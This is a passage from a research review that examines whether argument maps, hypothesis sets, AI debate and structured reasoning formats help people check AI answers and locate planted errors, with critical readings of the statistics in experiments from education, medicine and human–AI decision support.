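Experiments with finished maps give little evidence that people judge an argument better when they are given a map of it, even though the course results might suggest this. However, few of these experiments tested judgement directly.

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as a map or as text. The students with maps remembered more of the argument but didn't understand it any better.

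*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports further experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 131 students studied 30 claims from the same argument. Those who read a map scored about 7.2 out of 28 on a memory test, and those who read text scored 5.2. In the comprehension test, students judged whether each of 12 claims from the argument supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. Map readers averaged 6.6 and text readers 7.2, a difference that chance could explain. Guessing every answer would give an average of 6, so neither group had understood much.

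In the second experiment, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument of either 30 or 50 claims about the causes of aggression. The researchers tested the students' memory of it immediately and again a week later, when 199 returned. The table shows average scores out of 24.

| | Map | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 claims, immediately | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| 30 claims, a week later | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 claims, immediately | 6.5 | 5.3 |
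| 50 claims, a week later | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The maps helped at first, but a week later their advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Length mattered more than layout, since students who read the longer map remembered less than students who read the shorter text. This is a reason to cut the number of claims in an AI model's answer before mapping them.

We can learn little about overseers from these experiments, because the students took the comprehension test from memory, after the researchers had collected the materials. Overseers normally have the AI's answer in front of them. With the map still on the desk, the students could have answered every question by looking at the colours of the boxes. A reader who can see that a map presents a claim as support for the conclusion may still not know whether the claim does support it.

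An experiment with causal diagrams, which use arrows to link causes to their effects, had a more encouraging result. Undergraduates had to predict the effects of different policies. Some had only a text, some had the text and a correct diagram, and some had the text and a tool for drawing their own. On a test with these materials, the students given the correct diagram made more correct inferences than either other group. On a later test with text alone, the students who had practised drawing diagrams did best, even though they didn't draw any during that test.

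Receiving a diagram therefore helped students with the current problem, while drawing diagrams built a skill they could use later. An overseer with a queue of answers to check may care more about the first benefit. But the students could rely on the diagram because it was correct and contained information they lacked. An overseer has to decide whether the diagram is correct, and the experiment didn't test that.

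### Proofs in a structured layout

Mathematical proofs provide another test of finished structures. Written proofs are usually linear, with each step following from earlier ones. In 1983, the mathematician Uri Leron proposed arranging proofs in levels instead. Level 1 gives the overall plan, Level 2 shows how to carry out each part, and lower levels supply the details. Short passages between levels can explain why the proof takes this approach.

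One of Leron's examples proves that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. The linear version runs roughly as follows:

1. Any product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 also leaves a remainder of 1.
2. Suppose there are only finitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3, and call them 3, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Let M = 4 × p₂ × … × pₙ + 3, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.
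4. None of the listed primes divides M, and neither does 2.
5. All the prime factors of M must therefore leave a remainder of 1, so by step 1 M does too, which contradicts step 3.

The structured version starts with the plan to construct a number M that has a prime factor of the right kind but is not divisible by any prime on the list. It then explains why two simpler choices of M fail, defines M, and checks that it has both properties. The fact in step 1 comes last, at Level 3, because it is a supporting detail.

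Many mathematics teachers recommended this layout, but there was little evidence that it worked. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested it on 300 mathematics students from leading US universities. Each student read one proof online, in either the linear or the structured layout, and then answered questions without looking back at it. The first proof in the table uses familiar calculus methods to show that an equation has no solution other than zero. The second is the proof about primes.

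| Question | Zero proof, linear | Zero proof, structured | Primes proof, linear | Primes proof, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Adapt the idea to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Identify how a step is justified or used | 85% and 85% | 88% and 80% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of the nine differences are statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The structured layout helped students recognise a good summary of the zero proof, but this result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The structured layout's worse result on the example question is harder to dismiss because the difference is so large. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the linear proof gives a procedure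 students can follow step by step, while the structured version spreads the same steps across several levels.

The structured layout made no clear difference on questions about how a step is justified or used. These questions are the most relevant to finding errors, because an overseer has to trace the same links. The layout also didn't change how well students thought they had understood the proofs.

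Interviews with 18 other students suggest why the layout didn't help more. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around. One had forgotten a claim by the time the proof returned to it, and drew arrows on the page to keep track. A format that separates the plan from the details can split up related points that were next to each other in the original, so readers have to search for the connections. Some students liked having the plan first, but mostly when they already knew the method.

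The students had almost no experience with the layout, and two reviewers of the paper and many people who heard talks about the research thought the structured proof about primes was needlessly complicated. More practice or a better example might have produced a better result, but a short written introduction to the format didn't improve scores. Fuller and colleagues also describe another study, in which software highlighted the logical links between parts of a proof and let students ask for explanations. Those students scored no higher than students who read the same proof as ordinary text.

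### Finding flaws in a finished structure

Those experiments used only correct proofs, so they can't show whether a layout helps people notice mistakes. Undergraduates are generally unreliable at judging whether a proof is valid, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

*ENDER* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 US secondary school students found flaws in geometry proofs. The proofs were in the traditional two-column format, which lists statements on one side and reasons on the other. Some students used an ordinary digital version, while others used ENDER, software that draws arrows from each step to the earlier steps it relies on and marks the facts on a diagram of the shapes. The students with ENDER were significantly better at finding and correcting errors. *Augmented Proof* (2025), a conference abstract by members of the same team, reports a similar advantage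 for a related design, but it may describe an earlier stage of the same work rather than a separate result.

However, ENDER checks the proof as well as rearranging it. In one example, a student tries to prove that two triangles are identical by using a theorem that requires two matching pairs of sides and a matching pair of angles between them. The proof never shows that those angles match. ENDER compares the step with the theorem's requirements, colours the angles red and draws a broken arrow with a red question mark. The software therefore locates the error for the user, who then has to understand and repair it.

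The experiment shows that an automated check can help when its results appear in the right place on a map. It doesn't show that arrows alone would help, and with only 12 students, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The check also depends on geometry theorems having exact requirements that a program can look up. The argument about the payment company has no such requirements, so a map of it could look complete even if it left out the unstated premise.

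Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the diagram when they published their 2018 study. In these experiments, people new to argument analysis read short arguments and answer questions about their structure, with either a map or a matching description in words to consult. This design removes the differences in teaching and practice. However, it tests only whether readers can identify an argument's structure, and an overseer must also notice when the argument is wrong.

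## Does seeing several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, improve decisions?

An argument map usually sets out the case for one conclusion, while a hypothesis set puts several possible conclusions side by side and leaves the choice to the reader. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision-support software should often take the hypothesis-set approach.

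### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, a computer scientist, imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always recommends an answer, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller proposes software that works like Prudence, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster, though people don't always prefer the help that leads to the best decisions.

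The argument for evaluative AI is partly that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. People who trust the software follow its recommendation even when it is wrong, while those who don't trust it reject the recommendation even when it is right and then get little other help from the software.

Miller's argument also draws on research into how experts decide. According to that research, they use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence about each one. A doctor doing this wants to know what explains the patient's symptoms. When software gives a recommendation with an explanation, the doctor also has to work out why the software produced that output.

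Evaluative AI is meant for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough for someone to explore the options. An overseer who must approve hundreds of answers a day is outside that scope.

### Tests against recommendations

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) reported the first controlled test in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 non-experts to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and a model's analysis of those facts.

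The analysis measured how strongly a fact x supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence, log(P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)). If good construction is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, the ratio is 3, its logarithm is positive, and good construction supports the hypothesis that a house is high-priced. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so the fact counts against the hypothesis. A cell marked "consistent" in an ACH matrix doesn't specify how much more or less likely the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

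One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence, but not which price it referred to. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices and no recommendation. In the table, over-reliance (the same as over-trust) means agreeing with the model's wrong answers, and under-reliance (the same as under-trust) means disagreeing with its right ones.

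| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for a hidden recommendation | Evidence for and against every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people the hypothesis set greatly reduced over-reliance without slowing them down. This group also had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right (lower is better). But no group did well, since always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

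The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with a recommendation, the hypothesis set lowered over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about 7. If those rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the hypothesis set would be better than a recommendation only when the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time. People might behave differently with a model they knew to be reliable.

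In a smaller experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those shown the hypothesis set used the model's evidence more often, and some noticed when it was almost equally strong for two prices. But the hypothesis set did little to help them when the evidence was misleading. For one high-priced house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and everyone shown the hypothesis set chose "medium".

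A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The AI model was correct about three-quarters of the time. Unlike the house-price experiment, this one included a group with no AI help.

| | Brier score | Average time for each estimate |
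|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Chance could explain the differences in the Brier scores, because each person made only four estimates, but the extra time people spent reading evidence was unlikely to be due to chance. In the last group, which followed Miller's proposal most closely, only 63% of people opened both sides of the evidence every time. When people described their reasoning afterwards, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 in the last group. Some people had evidently relied on the software for part of their reasoning, even though it made no recommendations.

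Miller later co-authored a study that also found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people in Britain solve word puzzles by deciding whether a theme was present among 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as the others but took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

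The layouts did affect how much evidence people wanted before accepting a theme. This threshold is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of real themes people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower c means people accept themes more readily, whether real or false. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance.

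Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", and an overseer who accepted answers more readily because of a recommendation would miss more errors. But people in this experiment were already very cautious, so saying yes more often wasn't necessarily a mistake. The gap between evidence alone and a plain recommendation was also small and might be due to chance.

Experts under time pressure may want a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 medical staff decided whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Staff made more correct decisions with an AI summary and a recommendation than with no AI. With the summary alone, they did not do significantly better than with no AI, or significantly worse than with the summary and recommendation. The summary organised the patient's information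 but did not argue for and against each treatment, so the study only partly tested evaluative AI.

### Reading two opposed cases

Another way to present rival answers is to have AI models argue for them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with either one explanation from ChatGPT or two, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People who saw two explanations were more accurate than those who saw one when the single explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. People mostly chose whichever side seemed more convincing.

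Later researchers compared debate, in which the two sides answer each other, with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, and could ask questions in both.

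Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61% to 60%. The single adviser talked people with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate. Sceptics also did better with debate, but the difference could be due to chance. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.23 compared with 0.34 for the single adviser.

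The comparison between debate and a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser was right, which the researchers set at about half the time. People ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with a wrong one, based on combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues report for different kinds of session. At those rates, a single adviser would match debate if it was right about 70% of the time and beat it if it was right more often. Seeing two opposed cases therefore helps people when the adviser would be bad, but lowers their accuracy when the adviser would be good.

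*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among people with a single adviser.

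The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even guessing again would have raised its score. At the end, it was 9 percentage points ahead of the group with a single adviser. The percentages imply that the two groups had 92 and 80 people, and for groups that size a standard calculation gives a range for the difference from 6 points worse to 24 points better. The experiment is good evidence that people changed their minds for the better after a debate, but weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser.

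Letting several readers vote after a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and further discussion among them did not raise it any further. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of people were right after reading, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others for a second check, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

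### Deliberate reflection in medicine

Doctors call a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms a differential diagnosis. Some researchers have doctors examine this list in a fixed order, a procedure called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. Doctors read the case and give a first diagnosis. They list the findings for it, the findings against it, and the findings they would expect if it were correct but don't see. They then think of alternative diagnoses and do the same for each.

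Suppose a patient becomes breathless soon after a long flight, with a cough and a sharp pain in the chest, and the doctor first thinks of pneumonia. The notes might look like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | cough, breathlessness, chest pain | sudden onset | fever |
| Blood clot in the lung | sudden onset, breathlessness, chest pain, long flight | nothing so far | swollen leg |

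The last column is easy to overlook because nothing in the patient's notes draws attention to the absence of a fever. The hypothesis set in the checkout example didn't have this column. With it, the owner might have asked what else should have happened if the new version had caused the failure.

Trials of deliberate reflection go back at least to Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), who had 42 hospital doctors in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some simple and some complex, either by recognising a familiar pattern or by reflecting. Research has found that deliberate reflection helps mainly in complex cases. Two reviews of methods for reducing diagnostic errors rank it among the most effective and consistent, according to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*.

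Trial results are mixed. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports that students were no more accurate with a short or long version of guided reflection than with first impressions. One possible reason is that students already reason step by step, so their "first impressions" may have involved some reflection. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) compared students who reflected with a control group, using 61 students diagnosing skin diseases. Reflection improved accuracy, but it didn't make the students' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

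It is also unclear how much listing the evidence for and against each hypothesis matters. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) asked doctors in Switzerland to return to difficult cases and reflect on the initial diagnosis. Accuracy improved whichever kind of evidence the doctors looked for. Much of the benefit may therefore come from looking at the case again, which an overseer could do without a special format. The doctors also did the reflecting themselves, whereas an AI system can give an overseer the finished list.

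### When an AI writes the list

Several trials have found that doctors list the right diagnosis more often when they have AI help. In one, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), 20 doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases. Their lists of up to ten diagnoses included the right one 36% of the time without help, 44% with search engines and other standard resources, and 52% when they also had AMIE, an AI system for diagnosis. AMIE's own lists included it 59% of the time, so the doctors didn't get the system's full benefit.

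A 2026 trial with simulated patients, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had a similar result. Physicians named the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. But these measures count the right diagnosis anywhere on a list, and a patient needs the doctor to act on it.

Most of these trials compare AI help with other help or none, so they can't show whether the list format caused the gains. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did compare formats. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of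 the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model's first choice was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong first choice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

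Only the gain with the chain of thought was statistically significant. The last row gives ranges because the results depended on whether the model's explanation was right even though its diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists with the list followed wrong diagnoses far more often than the others did, although a list of alternatives is supposed to make this less likely. In three of the seven cases where the list began with a wrong diagnosis, the right one was further down.

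However, the model made different mistakes in each format. When Spitzer and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 96% with the list, 94% with the chain of thought, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without AI. The chain of thought no longer had an advantage over the list, although this comparison leaves out the cases in which the formats could have differed most. The advantage also shrank to about 4 points, which could be due to chance, when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

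The list also gave reasons for each diagnosis but didn't systematically give reasons against it, and its order showed the radiologists which diagnosis the model ranked highest. It was therefore closer to five ranked recommendations than to evaluative AI. The trial gives reason for caution about ranked lists, but it doesn't settle whether a full set of hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, would work better than a chain of thought.

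Doctors in ordinary practice also tend to choose from the list they are given. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84% of the time, and the top one 61% of the time. The list may have been very good, or the clinicians may have stopped looking beyond it. We can't tell which from these figures, because the clinicians chose after seeing the list.

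### Missing and token hypotheses

Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. They cite psychological research on fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. By their account, people shown more branches find the diagram more complete and are less likely to think of what it omits. The model's list omitted the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases. But the trial didn't compare lists of different lengths, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

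Leaving out possible causes could make the listed ones seem much more likely. Suppose the shop owner would give a 40% probability to the new version of the software, 20% to the payment company, 30% to an expired security certificate and 10% to anything else. The model lists only the first two. If the owner divides all the probability between them in the same proportions, the new version rises from 40% to 67%, even though the owner has learned nothing about it.

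Ruling out a weak rival can create a similar illusion, because it barely raises the favourite's probability. If the favourite has a probability of 50% and the model rules out a rival that had only 2%, the favourite rises to 50 ÷ 98, or about 51%. Ruling out a rival with 30% would raise it to 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. Both cases show one hypothesis surviving and another rejected, so the overseer has to ask how plausible the rejected hypothesis was before the model argued against it.

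Models may argue weakly for rival hypotheses even when no one intends them to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, researchers told ChatGPT to argue opposite sides, but it sometimes gave the same verdict in both explanations. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one. A weak case against the model's answer can help the reader when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the weak case is the one for the correct answer.

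Overseers could protect themselves by writing down their own hypotheses before they read the model's. Miller's Prudence works this way, with the user proposing the options. But this may make the model's suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed their own hypotheses, but barely helped if they came afterwards.

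### Splitting one possibility into several

A list can also distort judgement by dividing one hypothesis into parts, because people tend to give the parts more total probability than the whole. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. In two earlier experiments that Mandel and colleagues describe, students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack, and the separate chances of an attack by Al Qaeda and by anyone else. On average, the last two estimates added up to 2.4 times the first.

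The same effect appears in the four probabilities the British analysts gave for the detainee's tribe, which added up to far more than 100%. The analysts also gave one probability that his tribe was hostile and one that it was friendly, and these two should have added up to the same total as the four.

| Average total probability | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate tribes | 177% | 154% |
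| Hostile and friendly | 95% | 98% |

The analysts had the same evidence for both sets of questions, and the totals were close to 100% when there were only two options. Mandel and colleagues use support theory, a psychological account in which people judge a hypothesis by how strong the evidence for it seems compared with the evidence for its alternative. Naming each part of a hypothesis separately can bring more supporting evidence to mind.

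A model could therefore make an explanation look more likely just by listing it in more detail. Suppose the shop owner gives 55% to the new version and 45% to the payment company. The model then splits the first hypothesis into a faulty card form, a wrong setting and a damaged file. The owner gives these 30%, 25% and 20%, and leaves the payment company at 45%. The new version now has 75% out of a total of 120%. Scaling the total down to 100% leaves it with 62.5%, which is still higher than the 55% it had before the split.

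The same effect could help with omissions, because a vague entry such as "anything else" will probably get more attention once someone divides it into specific possibilities. But the overseer would then need to divide every hypothesis to about the same level of detail. A simpler check is to ask for the probability that the leading hypothesis is true and the probability that it is false, since the analysts' totals were nearly right when they judged only two options.

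## Do people find more errors in AI answers when the reasoning is structured?

The experiments on hypothesis sets mostly measured whether people chose the right answer, but an overseer often has to judge the reasoning behind one answer and find the step where it goes wrong. Two teams tested this by planting errors in AI reasoning and showing it to people in different formats, and their results seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that people caught and located more errors with an interactive graph than with a plain chain of thought, while Lim and colleagues found that people located errors best, and raised the fewest false alarms, with a plain chain of thought.

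### School arithmetic as an interactive graph

Zhou and colleagues used school word problems that take four to seven steps to solve. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The solution multiplies 10 by 6 to get a width of 60 inches, converts this to 5 feet, finds a length of 10 feet in the same way, and multiplies the two to get 50 square feet. Each wrong solution contained one of nine types of error, such as a wrong unit conversion, a miscalculation or a missing step.

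A language model produced four versions of each solution:

- The plain chain of thought gives the steps as ordinary text.
- The interactive chain of thought shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and back.
- The interactive program of thought writes each step as a line of simplified code, such as "width = 10 × 6", and lets the reader run the lines one by one.
- The interactive graph draws a box for each quantity, with arrows from "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to "60 inches". It is a dependency map that the reader can also step through.

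All three interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The plain text had none of these aids.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 125 undergraduates to one format and asked them to judge ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
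|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format beat plain text on the first two measures. The reported effect size for the graph means that a randomly chosen person from the graph group would outscore one from the plain-text group about three times in four, counting each tie as half a win. Chance could explain the differences in time.

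The graph group caught more errors than the plain-text group. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, and the graph group judged an average of 8.56 of the ten correctly. At most one of those right verdicts was about the correct solution, so the group caught between 7.56 and 8.56 of the nine errors on average, or 84% to 95%. The same calculation gives 71% to 82% for plain text. The ranges don't overlap, so the graph group caught more errors however either group judged the correct solution. However, the share of right verdicts doesn't by itself show that the graph helped people tell right solutions from wrong ones, because rejecting every solution would have scored 90%.

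Their false-alarm rate is much less certain, because each group gave only about 31 verdicts on correct solutions. If three of the 31 were false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but say that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per person and that tired participants would have given worse data.

It is also unclear how much the graph itself helped. The interactive text had the same summary, colours and step buttons as the graph, but no boxes or arrows. It improved verdicts by 7 points, compared with 12 for the graph, and identification of the faulty step by 13 points, compared with 19. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in the share of right verdicts. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the summary, colours and buttons, which a designer could add to any chain of thought.

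The paper also mistakenly reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, faulty steps and time. H measures how much the groups' rankings differ, and three separate outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The figure for time is the least believable, because the averages differ by less than seven seconds while individual times varied by about 40 seconds. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats, and these support the gains over plain text, although the gain in verdicts with interactive text was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

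The formats didn't differ significantly for any one of the nine error types, so the experiment can't show which errors a graph makes easier to catch. The problems were also easy for the participants, who had all taken mathematics beyond high school. They could work out an answer and compare it with the model's, which people overseeing harder work often can't do.

### Six formats for the same problem

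Lim and colleagues compared six formats that researchers had designed to improve models' answers. A problem from the study's prompts shows how the formats differ: Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more, and the question is how many they have together.

- *Standard input/output* asks the model for the answer directly, without prompting it to reason.
- *Zero-shot chain of thought* tells the model to think step by step. It works out that Anna has 7 apples, then adds 5 and 7 to get 12. This is the plain chain of thought.
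- *Self-consistency* has the model write five chains of thought and takes the most common answer.
- *Plan-and-Solve* has the model write a plan (find Anna's apples, then add Elsa's) before carrying it out.
- *Least-to-Most* splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. It asks how many apples Anna has, then how many they have together.
- *Buffer of Thoughts* retrieves a general template for similar problems from a library and fills in the details.

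The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in all six formats. They kept only the problems it got right every time, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Fifty students each judged one problem in all six formats, in random order. For each solution, they could name a faulty step, say there was no error or say they couldn't tell. About half the solutions contained an error, so the experiment is much more informative about false alarms than one in which nine in ten solutions do.

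| | Errors noticed | Right step, when people named one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input/output | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
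| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, so the experiment doesn't show that structure makes errors harder to notice. The evidence favoring the plain chain of thought is in the other two columns.

The false-alarm result is weak because the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% represent only two and five false alarms. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Pooling Plan-and-Solve, Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts gives 14 false alarms in 73 judgements, which is still too few to rule out chance. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the solution was correct, so some people may have found a structured solution hard to follow without believing it was wrong.

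The result on locating errors is stronger. People located errors more accurately with plain chain of thought than with Plan-and-Solve or Buffer of Thoughts, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Plain chain of thought was not clearly better than Least-to-Most, with 21 of 22 people finding the right step compared with 19 of 21. These figures leave out people who missed the error or couldn't tell where it was. Among everyone who saw a wrong solution, 88% found the right step with plain chain of thought, 73% with Least-to-Most, 50% with Plan-and-Solve and 44% with Buffer of Thoughts.

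Plan-and-Solve's low score may partly reflect how the researchers graded people's answers. A false number in a plan can appear again when the model carries out the plan. Someone who pointed to the repeated number would probably get no credit, but an overseer who did so would still be close to the mistake. Standard input/output answers may contain little reasoning to point to.

The types of error also differed between formats. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual problems only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, where they could change a fact without editing the source text. This extra type of error might have lowered the score for Buffer of Thoughts, but it can't explain the score for Plan-and-Solve, whose errors came from the same arithmetic and logic problems as those in the plain chain of thought.

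Another problem is that the model wrote each solution from a different prompt, so the solutions differed in length, wording and detail as well as layout. A solution with more parts gives people more places to suspect a mistake. Each student also saw the same problem six times. By the last format they probably knew the right answer, which may help explain why they noticed so many errors. The random order spreads this advantage evenly over the formats, but the repetition still makes the test easier than checking an answer to a new problem.

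Even people who found the step with the error often misunderstood what was wrong with it. Across all six formats, they named the right type of error in only 43 of 109 cases. The structured formats also didn't make the most important steps more obvious, which is one of the hopes for such formats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, students' agreement on which step mattered most was 0.30 for the plain chain of thought, 0.26 for Plan-and-Solve, 0.19 for Least-to-Most and 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts.

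### What the students preferred

At the end, the students chose the format they thought was best for several purposes. The table leaves out the three less popular formats and the students who saw no difference.

| Best format for | Plain chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve | Least-to-Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the model solved the problem | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 6 | 9 |
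| Finding where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Feeling confident about whether to trust the reasoning | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Evaluating the solution critically | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Evaluating AI answers overall | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Lim and colleagues are partly right to conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them verify answers. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes overall but had the second-lowest score for locating errors, and 31 of the 50 students chose Plan-and-Solve, Least-to-Most or Buffer of Thoughts. But Plan-and-Solve beat the plain chain of thought by only two votes. The students also made some good judgments. Their first choice for detecting errors was the plain chain of thought, and their first choice for locating errors, Least-to-Most, scored almost as well as the plain chain of thought.

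The biggest gap was in confidence, where only four students said the plain chain of thought made them most confident about whether to trust the reasoning. Yet students gave it the highest average rating for how far they would rely on each solution (4.04 out of 5, against 3.88 for Plan-and-Solve and 3.52 for Least-to-Most). An organisation that chooses its format by asking staff which they like could get a different answer depending on how it words the question.

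### How many flags would be justified?

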